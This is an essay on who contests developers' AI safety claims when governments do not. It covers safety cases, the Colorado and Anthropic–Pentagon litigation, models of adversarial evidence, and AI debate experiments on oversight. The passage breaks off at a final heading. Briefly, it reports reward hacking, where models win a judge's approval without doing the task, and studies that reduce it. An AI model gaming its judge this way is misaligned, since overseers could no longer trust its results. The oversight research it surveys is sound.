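# Who argues the other side when the government does not: substitute advocates in the review of AI safety claims

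## AI safety claims and the government advocate who does not appear

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence decide when a model is ready for release and what its users may do with it. They base these decisions on AI safety claims, which are statements, usually by the developer, that a system's risk is low enough for a given use or release. The developer runs most of the tests behind the claim, writes up the results, and earns money if others accept them. People who worry about this arrangement often look to the government to argue the other side. Sometimes the government does not, and the opposition has to come from a substitute advocate, meaning any other person or body that takes on the role, such as a court-appointed lawyer or an outside team that tries to break the system.

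A dispute between Anthropic, an American AI company, and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) provides an example of such a claim. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used a special version of Anthropic's model Claude since March 2025. The accompanying usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic describes its usage policy as ruling out applications "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", so the policy amounts to a claim that the model is safe enough for some military work but not yet for other military work.

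Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the department his reasons by email over the winter of 2025–26. The company had concluded from training and testing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. It also thought that in domestic surveillance the model might collect more about Americans than its user intended. These claims are as much about how the model is used as about the model itself, so anyone who wants to contest them has to know what people will do with the system as well as how it scores on tests.

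The example is unusual in that the developer argued for the limit and the customer argued against it. More often, a developer argues that its system is safe to release, in documents such as system cards and risk reports. A system card describes how the company trained a new model, which dangerous abilities it tested for, and what the tests found. In a risk report, the developer goes further and argues how large the risks of its models are. A reader could accept every number in a system card and still not know why the developer thinks they show the risk is acceptable.

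A safety case is the most demanding kind of safety claim for a developer to make. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The argument starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. The developer sets an objective, argues that the system meets it, supplies evidence for each step, and states the argument's scope.

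Their illustrative sketch concerns a trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free account can use. The sketch treats the risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the model is too weak to cause such harm even if it tried. To support this, the developer asks experts which abilities a model would need to do serious damage, draws a red line at each, and tests whether the model crosses any. The developer also allows a margin for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and equip it with tools, and for some further training. Once these changes use up the margin, the case lapses and the developer must write a new one.

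An opponent can challenge specific steps in an argument set out this way. For example, the experts may have set the red lines too high, or the testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability. A specific reason to doubt a step in a safety case is called a defeater. Buhl and colleagues also report a long-standing criticism from other industries that safety cases give false assurance because they are hard to write adequately or review effectively. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. Their scheme puts a reviewer between the developer and the decision-maker, but it leaves open who the reviewer is and whether the reviewer tries to refute the argument or only checks that it is complete.

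### The public bodies that could answer

In the United States, the obvious federal candidate for this role is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within the Commerce Department's standards agency that tests AI models. It works through voluntary agreements with developers and has no statutory power to demand a model or delay a release. The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has tested models before release under similar arrangements, and Parliament has not given it power to compel developers to cooperate. Both bodies employ people who can find serious faults in a model, but neither has the job of opposing a release, and testers who hand their findings back to the developer are not acting as advocates.

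The European Union's AI Office has stronger legal powers. It is part of the European Commission, which under the EU's AI Act can evaluate a general-purpose model and require its provider to hand over documents, restrict the model or take it off the market. The Commission can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August 2026.

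In California, a 2025 law on frontier models forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. No other American law comes as close to giving a public official a mandate to contest AI safety claims as such. In other states, the attorney general's power to sue usually comes from consumer protection law, the route Colorado took.

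An executive order of December 2025 set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy (National Law Review, 2026). A state attorney general who wants to contest a developer's claim may therefore first have to defend the underlying statute against federal lawyers.

### Five ways to be absent

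An absent advocate is a public body that is expected to contest a claim but declines to, cannot, or does not exist. These three situations call for different remedies.

An agency that once defended a rule or a finding may later argue against it or join the party it used to oppose. Courts have seen this often enough to have a remedy, which is to appoint a lawyer to argue the abandoned position.

An agency may also withdraw by dropping the case, letting a deadline pass, or agreeing to a pause before it has argued anything. It then makes no argument, whereas an agency that changes sides argues for the developer.

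Secrecy can keep a public body from taking part in a review, because the evidence is classified or because the developer treats it as a trade secret. The military version of Claude has a monitoring system that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or directly observe how the department uses the model. If the company that built the system cannot see this information, a civilian regulator without clearance presumably could not either.

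Some bodies have the authority to review AI safety claims but lack the expertise or access. They may have no staff who can run the relevant tests, or they may have only the access to the model that an ordinary customer has. Buhl and colleagues list the capacity to review safety cases among the things that both regulators and developers still have to build.

In many cases, nobody was ever assigned to argue the other side. No American federal agency licenses frontier models, so when a developer announces that a new model is safe enough to release, no federal official has the duty to reply.

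The distinctions matter because a substitute who makes up for one kind of absence can be useless for another. A skilled appellate lawyer can defend an abandoned legal position from the existing record, but could do little about a claim that a model lacks dangerous abilities when only the developer has run the tests.

A public body that appears but argues badly should not be counted as absent. If losing or arguing weakly counted as absence, any disappointed observer could demand a second advocate, and no decision would be final.

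The other is lawful discretion. Enforcement bodies choose their cases, and an official who examines a claim, finds it sound and leaves it alone has done the job. Sometimes the law requires the official to wait. Until 2030, Colorado's present AI statute, described below, requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days' notice before suing if the company could still cure the violation. An attorney general who stays silent during those 60 days is following the statute. Cases where an agency does nothing and does not explain why are harder, because outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone examined the claim. A workable test is whether someone is about to make a decision that depends on the claim and will hear only one side of it.

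### Colorado's AI law

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, enacted in 2024, required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination". High-risk systems were those that play a substantial part in decisions on matters such as jobs, schooling and healthcare. Developers also had to disclose how they assessed and reduced the risk of discrimination to the state's attorney general, among others. The law dealt far more with discrimination than with catastrophic risk, but it is relevant here because it would have put developers' accounts of their own systems before a public official with the power to contest them.

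On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over the state's AI law. It argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague to follow, burdened interstate commerce and denied equal protection. On April 24 the US Justice Department moved to join the suit on xAI's side. This was the first time it had intervened in a challenge to a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued only equal protection. According to the National Law Review's summary, it said the law in effect forced companies to adjust their systems by race and sex to even out statistical disparities. It also objected to an exemption for systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Harmeet Dhillon, head of the department's Civil Rights Division, said that it "will not stand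 on the sidelines" (Justice Department, 2026).

Weiser did not oppose the intervention, though opposition would probably have failed, since the Civil Rights Act gives the federal government an unconditional right to enter equal protection cases that its attorney general certifies as important. On the same day, he and xAI jointly asked for a halt to the case and a pause in enforcement, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. A revised request added the Justice Department. The three parties cited the chance that legislators would soon replace or amend the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Weiser had his own doubts about the statute's timing. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) names him among the prominent Democrats who had pressed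 the legislature in 2025 to delay it. But he never conceded that the law was invalid, and by mid-November 2026 the docket held no brief from him on its validity.

Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) granted the pause on April 27. Weiser may not open an investigation or bring a case over any violation that occurs up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, and its wording does not limit it to xAI.

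One of Chung's reasons was that a stay "does not negatively impact nonparties". The nonparties included every Coloradan whom an algorithm might turn down for a job or a loan. Nobody in the case argued for them on this point, since all three parties wanted the pause. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group in Washington, objected the next day, when the order was already in force. *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026), in Colorado Politics, quotes the group's statement, which called the delay unfortunate and the harms to people's lives and livelihoods "real and documented".

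The legislature repealed the 2024 law, and efforts to change it began before the lawsuit. Governor Jared Polis had voiced reservations when he signed it, and lawmakers had already moved its start from February to June 2026. A working group that Polis convened published a plan for a narrower law in March, before xAI sued. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) traces the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, to that group's recommendations. According to the official history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bill was introduced on May 1, passed the Senate 34 to 1 on May 7 and the House 57 to 6 on May 9, and was signed on May 14. The suit may have hurried lawmakers, but the end of the session and the June deadline would have done that anyway.

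The new law is based on notice. From January 2027, developers must give technical documentation to the businesses that use their systems. Those businesses must tell consumers when they are dealing with such a system, explain its role after an adverse decision, and offer human review on request. The attorney general enforces the law. However, the official summary no longer lists a duty for developers to tell him how they assess and reduce discrimination, so he will have fewer of their claims to dispute.

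The pause is the part of this case that fits the definition of an absent advocate, because it was a decision that affected outsiders and the judge heard one side of it. Weiser was the official expected to contest the challenge, and he stepped back before arguing. His withdrawal was mild and arguably sensible, since he would have spent public money defending a law that the legislature was about to scrap. The Justice Department did not become an absent advocate by joining xAI, because nobody relies on it to defend state statutes. The repeal does not fit the definition either, because legislators argued over it and voted on it in the ordinary way. The court has not ruled on the law's validity, so it has not decided that question without a defense. The suit also did not depend on any claim by xAI that Grok was safe.

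A state could choose differently than Weiser did. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) records that Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, opposed xAI's emergency request to block the state's ban on AI "nudification" before it took effect on August 1, 2026.

### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon does not meet the definition because the government argued its side throughout, though the dispute may look like a stronger example of a government on the wrong side of a safety question.

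In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and set a deadline of February 27. On that day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, which can exclude a firm from defence contracts. Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, under two procurement statutes.

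On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, had given it no hearing beforehand, and had misused the statute. She called the government's record "slim". The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that came after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had also backed away from its main theory, that Anthropic kept a back door into its deployed models, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

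By contrast, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for it, the trade outlet MeriTalk reported. He reasoned that restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had stopped the model from doing things government users asked, so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might fail to engage. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that Congress had written the statute to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it did not cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on October 13. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration urged the court to refuse on November 18.

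Lin thought the government's case was poor, while two appellate judges thought a closely related case was good enough. The difference in statutes explains part of the gap. The government had lawyers in both California and Washington for what was basically one dispute, so a thin record is not the same thing as absence. The judges were deciding questions about procurement, speech and fair procedure, and neither ruling depended on whether Claude is reliable enough to run an autonomous weapon.

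The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from outsiders supporting Anthropic, including 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, and employees of OpenAI and Google. They volunteered to back a party that already had capable lawyers, whereas a substitute advocate takes up a side that would otherwise go unargued.

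### Who can stand in

A court-appointed amicus is a lawyer whom a court asks to argue a position that no party will argue, without representing a party. A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who contests secret evidence that the affected person may not see. A public advocate is a standing office or funded group that opposes applicants before a regulator on the public's behalf. A designated challenger is assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever the challenger believes. A red team tries to make a system or plan fail to find its weaknesses. An external reviewer examines the developer's written argument and evidence, as the research nonprofit METR has done for Anthropic. The reviewer may answer with a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion.

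## Why an opponent can improve a decision, and when it does not

Court-appointed lawyers, red teams and external reviewers do quite different work, but the argument for using any of them is much the same. A developer selects the evidence for its safety claim, and the official or executive who must act on the claim cannot find the rest alone. An opponent has a reason to look for it, and the decision-maker can judge between the two sides after hearing both. An opponent should improve the decision if these four premises hold, but each of them can fail.

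### The developer selects its evidence

A developer can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose it tests a model for a dangerous ability in ten ways and reports only the seven tests with reassuring results. Every number in the report is true, but readers will think the model is safer than the full set of tests suggests.

One could reply that a sensible reader would expect such omissions. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies parties who can withhold information but cannot falsify it. If a used-car seller won't disclose the mileage, the buyer assumes the worst. A seller whose car has average mileage therefore does better to disclose it. Then so does a seller whose car has slightly higher mileage, and so on, until only the sellers with the highest mileage gain from keeping quiet. Similarly, if readers counted every test missing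 from a system card as a failed test, the developer would have little reason to omit one, and no opponent would be necessary.

This works only if the decision-maker thinks strategically and is well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' preferences, as Milgrom and Roberts assume. To notice a missing test, for example, a reader has to know that a careful developer would have run it. Milgrom and Roberts found that when decision-makers fall short of this standard, competition between interested parties is not generally enough to bring out all the relevant information either, though it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

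The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, who extend this model, restate its condition for full disclosure: whatever the truth is, some party must want it known. A second AI company might not meet that condition, because if its own systems have the same weakness as the one under review, neither company would want it known.

### The decision-maker cannot find the rest alone

Instead of relying on an opponent, a decision-maker can investigate for itself. Lawyers call this inquisitorial procedure, as opposed to adversarial procedure, in which the parties bring the evidence. A regulator with enough staff and full access to a model could run the missing tests itself, and it would not be arguing for either side.

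Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, used a mathematical model to compare the two procedures and concluded that the adversarial one is strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The reason is the burden of proof. An arbitrator learns little when their own search finds nothing, but can draw an adverse conclusion when a party that probably has the evidence produces none. A safety case likewise puts the burden on the developer, because it presumes that the system is unsafe. In Shin's model, improving a party's information brings increasing returns, while improving an investigating arbitrator's information does not. This is a reason to give a challenger very good access to an AI model if it gets any access at all.

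Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither the adversarial nor the inquisitorial procedure always does better. The parties know more than an investigator, but an ideal investigator is neutral. In their model, each party produces its most favourable piece of evidence and the court bases its decision on the difference between the two, whereas the investigator averages all the evidence.

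Adversarial review can mislead a judge when one side has more resources. Suppose the scores on possible safety tests of a model are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so a fair summary is 50. The developer and its opponent each run four tests and show only the score that suits them best. On average, these scores are 80 and 20, and a judge who splits the difference arrives at 50. If the developer runs nine tests while the opponent can afford only one, the average scores become 90 and 50, and the same judge arrives at 70. She could correct for this if she knew how many tests each side had run. Requiring both sides to disclose every test, including those neither wants to show, would therefore partly make up for the opponent's smaller budget.

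### An opponent has a reason to look

Milgrom and Roberts assumed that the parties already hold the evidence. For many AI risks, nobody has the evidence because nobody has run the test. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked in *Advocates* whom a decision-maker should pay to gather evidence.

In their model, the decision-maker can leave things as they are or move in either of two opposite directions. For example, an AI system may be available only to a small group of customers. There may be a good reason to withdraw it and, independently, a good reason to open it to everyone. If neither reason exists, or both do, the company should leave access as it is. Searching for evidence of either reason takes an investigator effort K and succeeds with probability x. The decision-maker cannot see how hard anyone searches and cannot specify in a contract what evidence to find, so pay can depend only on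 the final decision.

Suppose one investigator is responsible for searching both sides. A bonus for leaving access unchanged would reward doing nothing, so the bonus has to be for a change. Searching one side produces a change with probability x. Searching both sides produces a change only if exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2x(1 − x). The second search therefore adds x(1 − 2x) to the chance of a bonus, which is less than the first search added, because a second discovery cancels the first. If x is a half or more, the second search adds nothing to that chance or lowers it, so no bonus, however large, will get the investigator to search both sides.

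Suppose instead that there are two advocates, one paid only if the company withdraws the system and the other only if it opens access. If both search, each wins with probability x(1 − x), and neither can lower its own chance of winning by searching. As an invented example, suppose x is 0.3. The single investigator needs a bonus of about 8.3K to make the second search worth the effort, and earns 3.5K on average for work that costs 2K. Each advocate needs a bonus of about 4.8K, and the two together earn 2K on average, which equals the cost of their effort.

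The result relies on the assumption that pay depends only on the decision. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, allows contracts that also depend on the information provided, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents. Dewatripont and Tirole also assume that investigators care only about money and effort, which is a more basic reason for doubt. Many people who evaluate AI systems presumably also want to know whether the systems are safe, which makes it less risky to rely on a single evaluator. Still, an evaluator whose employer cares about the launch date has less reason to keep looking for problems than one whose job is to find them.

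Paying people to win also gives them a reason to object when nothing is wrong. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models this by letting each party misrepresent evidence in its own favour at a cost. When that cost is low, an opponent can manufacture doubt, as tobacco companies did for decades about the link between smoking and cancer.

An opponent can also be wrong in good faith. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, in the Atlantic. The British government approved the plan based on Shell's estimate that about 50 tonnes of oil remained on board, which several outside studies had confirmed. Greenpeace estimated 5,500 tonnes. Shell gave up the plan under public pressure, and Greenpeace later apologised for its estimate.

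Someone who objects only because a manager told them to may have too little reason to look for flaws. Experiments on devil's advocates suggest that sincere dissenters do more than assigned ones to make a group reconsider.

### What a challenger's silence is worth

How much a decision-maker should learn from a challenger depends on two rates. One is how often the challenger finds a flaw that exists, and the other is how often it objects to a claim that is sound. Call these d and f, and let p be the chance of a serious flaw before the challenger looks. If the challenger then raises no objection, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance of a flaw:

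P(flaw, given silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If the challenger does object, the chance is:

P(flaw, given objection) = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

Suppose a safety claim has a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and a challenger finds 80% of such flaws and never raises a false one. The challenger will miss a flaw in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of all cases, and will correctly raise no objection in the 70% of cases where the claim is sound. When the challenger raises no objection, the chance of a flaw therefore falls from 30% to 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8%. If the challenger finds only 20% of flaws, the chance falls only to 0.24 / 0.94, or about 26%.

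| Flaws found (d) | Sound claims objected to (f) | Chance of a flaw after silence | Chance of a flaw after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| 20% | 0% | 26% | 100% |
| 80% | 50% | 15% | 41% |
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |

The third row shows a skilled challenger who also objects to half of all sound claims. An objection from this challenger raises the chance of a flaw only from 30% to about 41%, because most of its objections are to sound claims. Its silence is also weaker evidence that a claim is sound than it was in the first row. In the last row, the challenger objects equally often whether or not there is a flaw, so its opinion provides no information.

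A challenger in name only is most dangerous when the decision-maker overrates it. Suppose an official will approve a release only if the chance of a serious flaw is below 10%. Without a challenger, she puts the chance at 30% and refuses. With a challenger who finds 20% of flaws but who she believes finds 80%, she hears no objection, puts the chance at 8% and approves. The real chance is 26%, so by her own standard she should have refused, as she would have done without the review. An organisation that appoints a challenger should therefore have some idea of d and f before it is reassured by a lack of objections. Researchers have begun to measure detection rates for AI auditors by planting flaws.

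A second challenger adds less when it shares the first one's blind spots. If two challengers each find 80% of flaws, miss them independently of each other, and report none, the chance that a flaw exists falls below 2%. If they use the same tests and miss the same flaws, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 8%. The developer's own testing will already have caught many of the flaws that standard methods reveal, so an outsider who repeats those methods should expect to find a smaller share of those that remain.

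### The decision-maker can judge between the two

Someone who cannot assess a safety claim may also be unable to assess the objection to it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes two ways a person's check of an AI system's argument can go wrong. The check may let a false claim through even when done correctly, or the person may do it incorrectly. Better evidence from an opponent won't fix the second problem.

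Researchers have tested how well judges decide after hearing one side or both, mostly in the hope of using debate to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In the usual experiment, a less informed judge hears either two debaters on opposite sides or a single advocate, called a consultant, who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 members of its debate team, for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In each debate, a judge chose between two answers to a hard question about a science-fiction story. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

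Judges who heard two human debaters were right 84% of the time, against 74% for those who heard one human consultant. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. The experimenters added the consultancy condition in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over that time, so the exact size of the accuracy gap is somewhat uncertain.

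When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, the advantage of having an opponent disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with two AI debaters and 80% with one AI consultant. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much new evidence per round as the humans did, and judges rated them worse at answering each other. GPT-4 was also bad at defending a wrong answer, so a lone AI consultant was less likely than a lone human to mislead judges.

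*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with stronger AI debaters. The debaters generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with two debaters, 78% with one consultant and 60% with no help. AI judges that could not see the story reached 76%, 54% and 48% in the same three conditions. An AI judge became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were. This is probably the best experimental argument for an opponent, because it suggests that an opponent becomes more valuable as the claimant gets better at arguing.

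This result depends on the judges being able to trust the quotations, which a program had checked against the story. Khan and colleagues concede that without this check, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. In a dispute over an AI safety claim, test logs and access to the model would have to take the place of the quotations, and developers often treat both as confidential.

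#### Results from 2025 and 2026

In both experiments the debaters had a text that the judge could not read, so even a mediocre debater could give the judge new information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed that advantage in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A stronger AI model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. The critic was free to agree, and no model had to defend an answer it thought was false. Some earlier work did require this, which made the lone consultant look worse.

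The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from better handling of wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution and the judge checked less once a critic was present. In one of these pairings, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge had verified the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

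This is close to the nominal challenger of the worked example. A decision-maker who hears that somebody has already reviewed the claim may check it less carefully, and if the reviewer adds no skill, nobody has really checked it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and coding problems have answers that a computer can verify, which most safety claims do not. But the two conditions can also be stated for human reviewers. The critic must be better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge must check the criticism.

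Two other findings from the same experiments are relevant to how to spend a review budget. Adding a second consultant who also argued for an answer did not close the gap with debate on the coding problems, so the benefit came from the independent criticism, not the extra computation. A single critique without rebuttals gave nearly the whole benefit.

Judges in the reading experiments had no prior opinion about the stories, whereas people who review AI systems often have strong opinions about them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate beat consultancy for all five kinds of judge it tested on disputed factual claims. AI judges did best, at 78.5%, when they had the personas of particular people and the debaters knew those personas.

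In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. They recorded each person's answer before and after the AI systems argued. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. With two AI debaters, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With one AI consultant, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, yet people became more confident.

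The headline comparison is weaker than it looks because the debate group began ten points lower, which gave it more room to improve, and finished only nine points ahead, with roughly a hundred people in each condition. An accuracy of 57.6% on a two-answer question is also a poor basis for an important decision. Debate seems to have corrected some mistaken beliefs, but it left many others in place.

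The same study found mixed results for AI judges that were weaker than the debaters. After a debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though that fall could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An agency short of expert staff would need to test a cheap model before relying on it to judge between a developer and its critics.

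Panels of judges did not reliably fix the problem. Carro and colleagues had several copies of one AI model discuss a debate. In panels of three, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer gave it up only 17.7% of the time. Larger panels did no better. When the panel mixed different models and personas, discussion tended to move the minority in the right direction, and it improved the accuracy of seven-judge panels. Among the human judges, pooling votes weighted by confidence gave the best result, 65.3%, and discussion after the debate added nothing. This is the same shared blind spot, now among judges, and it is a reason to choose reviewers with different backgrounds and let them reach their verdicts separately.

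An opponent may also help before anyone judges the claim, because a claimant who expects a challenge has reason to make a better claim. There is early evidence of something like this in AI training. Models sometimes learn to win a judge's approval without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that adding a critic's turn during training, with another AI system as the judge, reduced this behaviour, and that the benefit emerged over the course of training. An earlier study with a different set-up found that debate training raised accuracy while reward hacking got worse, so it is too soon to say that opposition generally makes a claimant more honest.

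## Lawyers appointed by courts to argue an abandoned position

American judges rely on the parties to a lawsuit to find the best arguments on each side. When the government wins in a lower court and then decides that it should have lost, no party will defend the lower court's decision on appeal. The judges can then appoint a lawyer to defend it. Morrison (2021), in *To Decide or Not to Decide, That is the Question*, dates the Supreme Court's use of this practice to 1926 or earlier.

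### How an appointment works

*United States v. Moon Seals*, a sentencing appeal in the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, illustrates the steps. Malachi Moon Seals pleaded guilty to threatening members of Congress and their families. The trial judge gave him probation, and within days he threatened a former intelligence official. The judge then revoked the probation and sentenced him to 36 months in prison. The federal sentencing guidelines recommended 33 to 41 months for the original crimes but only 3 to 9 months for violating probation, so it mattered a great deal which range the judge started from. Under *United States v. Moore*, a 2022 decision of the same appeals court, judges had to impose one sentence for the original crime and then another for the violation.

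In January 2026 the Tenth Circuit agreed to rehear the case with all its judges and asked both sides whether *Moore* was right. On February 2 the Justice Department replied that it would not defend the two-step approach, though it still wanted to keep the 36-month sentence for other reasons. A week later the court appointed Frederick Yarger, a former solicitor general of Colorado, to defend *Moore*. The court said that the case "would benefit from full adversarial presentation" and that Yarger would not represent any party, according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit appoints ex-Colorado solicitor general to argue issue*. He had no client to instruct him and could not settle the case or appeal the result.

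Yarger's brief focused on the wording of the statutes. A judge who revokes probation must by law "resentence the defendant", and Yarger argued that this means sentencing the person again for the original crime. He also argued that the "or" between two sentencing provisions meant "and" in context, so judges should apply both. Tymkovich (2026) rejected both arguments for the majority in *United States v. Moon Seals*. He compared the second provision to a sign at a jazz club that sets the cover charge at $40, or $10 for members, so that no member would pay $50.

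On August 28 the court abandoned the two-step approach and sent Moon Seals back for a new sentence, with the 3-to-9-month range as the starting point. Yarger lost, though the dissent made some of the same arguments.

The Supreme Court's procedure is similar. When the solicitor general, who represents the federal government there, tells the justices that the government will no longer defend a ruling, they appoint a lawyer to defend it in a brief and at oral argument. The justices have historically done this once or twice a term, according to Howe, in *Justices appoint lawyer to argue restitution case in the fall*, but made five appointments in the 2024–25 term. By May 2025 they had already made three in the first nine cases scheduled for the next term. In a campaign finance case that month, the solicitor general suggested that the justices appoint someone to defend the ruling he was abandoning.

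### Other outsiders in a lawsuit

Courts also hear from outsiders who do different work from a court-appointed amicus:

| Role | How the person joins the case | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed amicus | The court chooses a lawyer | Argues an assigned position, or advises on a legal question |
| Volunteer amicus | Offers a brief, usually with the court's permission | Argues for whichever outcome it prefers |
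| Intervenor | Asks to become a party because the case affects its interests | Argues for itself and can offer evidence |
| Special master | The judge appoints someone to handle part of the case | Supervises evidence, holds hearings or recommends findings |
| Court-appointed expert | The judge appoints a witness | Gives technical evidence, which the parties can question |

A volunteer often helps a side that already has a lawyer. An intervenor can provide real opposition, but may have no right to continue the case alone. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), California's officials refused to defend the state's ban on same-sex marriage. The ban's sponsors intervened and defended it at trial, but the Supreme Court held that they had not suffered the kind of injury needed to appeal.

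A special master or an expert works for the judge and should be neutral. Either can supply facts that a lawyer arguing from the existing record cannot.

### *Seila Law*, *Ellingburg* and *Bob Jones*

*Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) concerned a law that let the president remove the bureau's director only for cause. Seila Law, a law firm resisting the bureau's demand for information, argued that this limit was unconstitutional. The bureau defended the limit in the lower courts, but at the Supreme Court the solicitor general represented the bureau and agreed with the firm. The justices appointed Paul Clement, a former solicitor general, to defend the limit. He did, but also urged them not to decide the question in a case where the parties agreed. The justices decided it and struck down the limit by five votes to four.

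In *Ellingburg v. United States*, the government abandoned a ruling in its own favour. It was using a 1996 law to keep collecting restitution from Holsey Ellingburg, a bank robber, for longer than earlier law allowed. The Constitution forbids retroactive increases in criminal punishment, but an appeals court had held that this did not apply because restitution under the 1996 law was a civil remedy. In May 2025 the solicitor general told the Supreme Court that he would not defend that reasoning, and the justices appointed John Bash, a former federal prosecutor, to do it. In January 2026 they unanimously held that the restitution was criminal punishment. The government could still argue in the appeals court that Ellingburg should lose for other reasons.

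Appointed lawyers sometimes win. The Internal Revenue Service denied Bob Jones University a tax exemption because of its segregationist policies, and an appeals court upheld the denial. The Reagan administration then concluded that Congress had not required the denial and prepared to restore the exemption. The Supreme Court appointed William Coleman, a civil rights lawyer and former transportation secretary, to defend the appeals court's decision, and in 1983 he won eight to one. The government's change of position would have harmed students at schools with similar policies, and nobody in the case represented them.

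### What a win rate can measure

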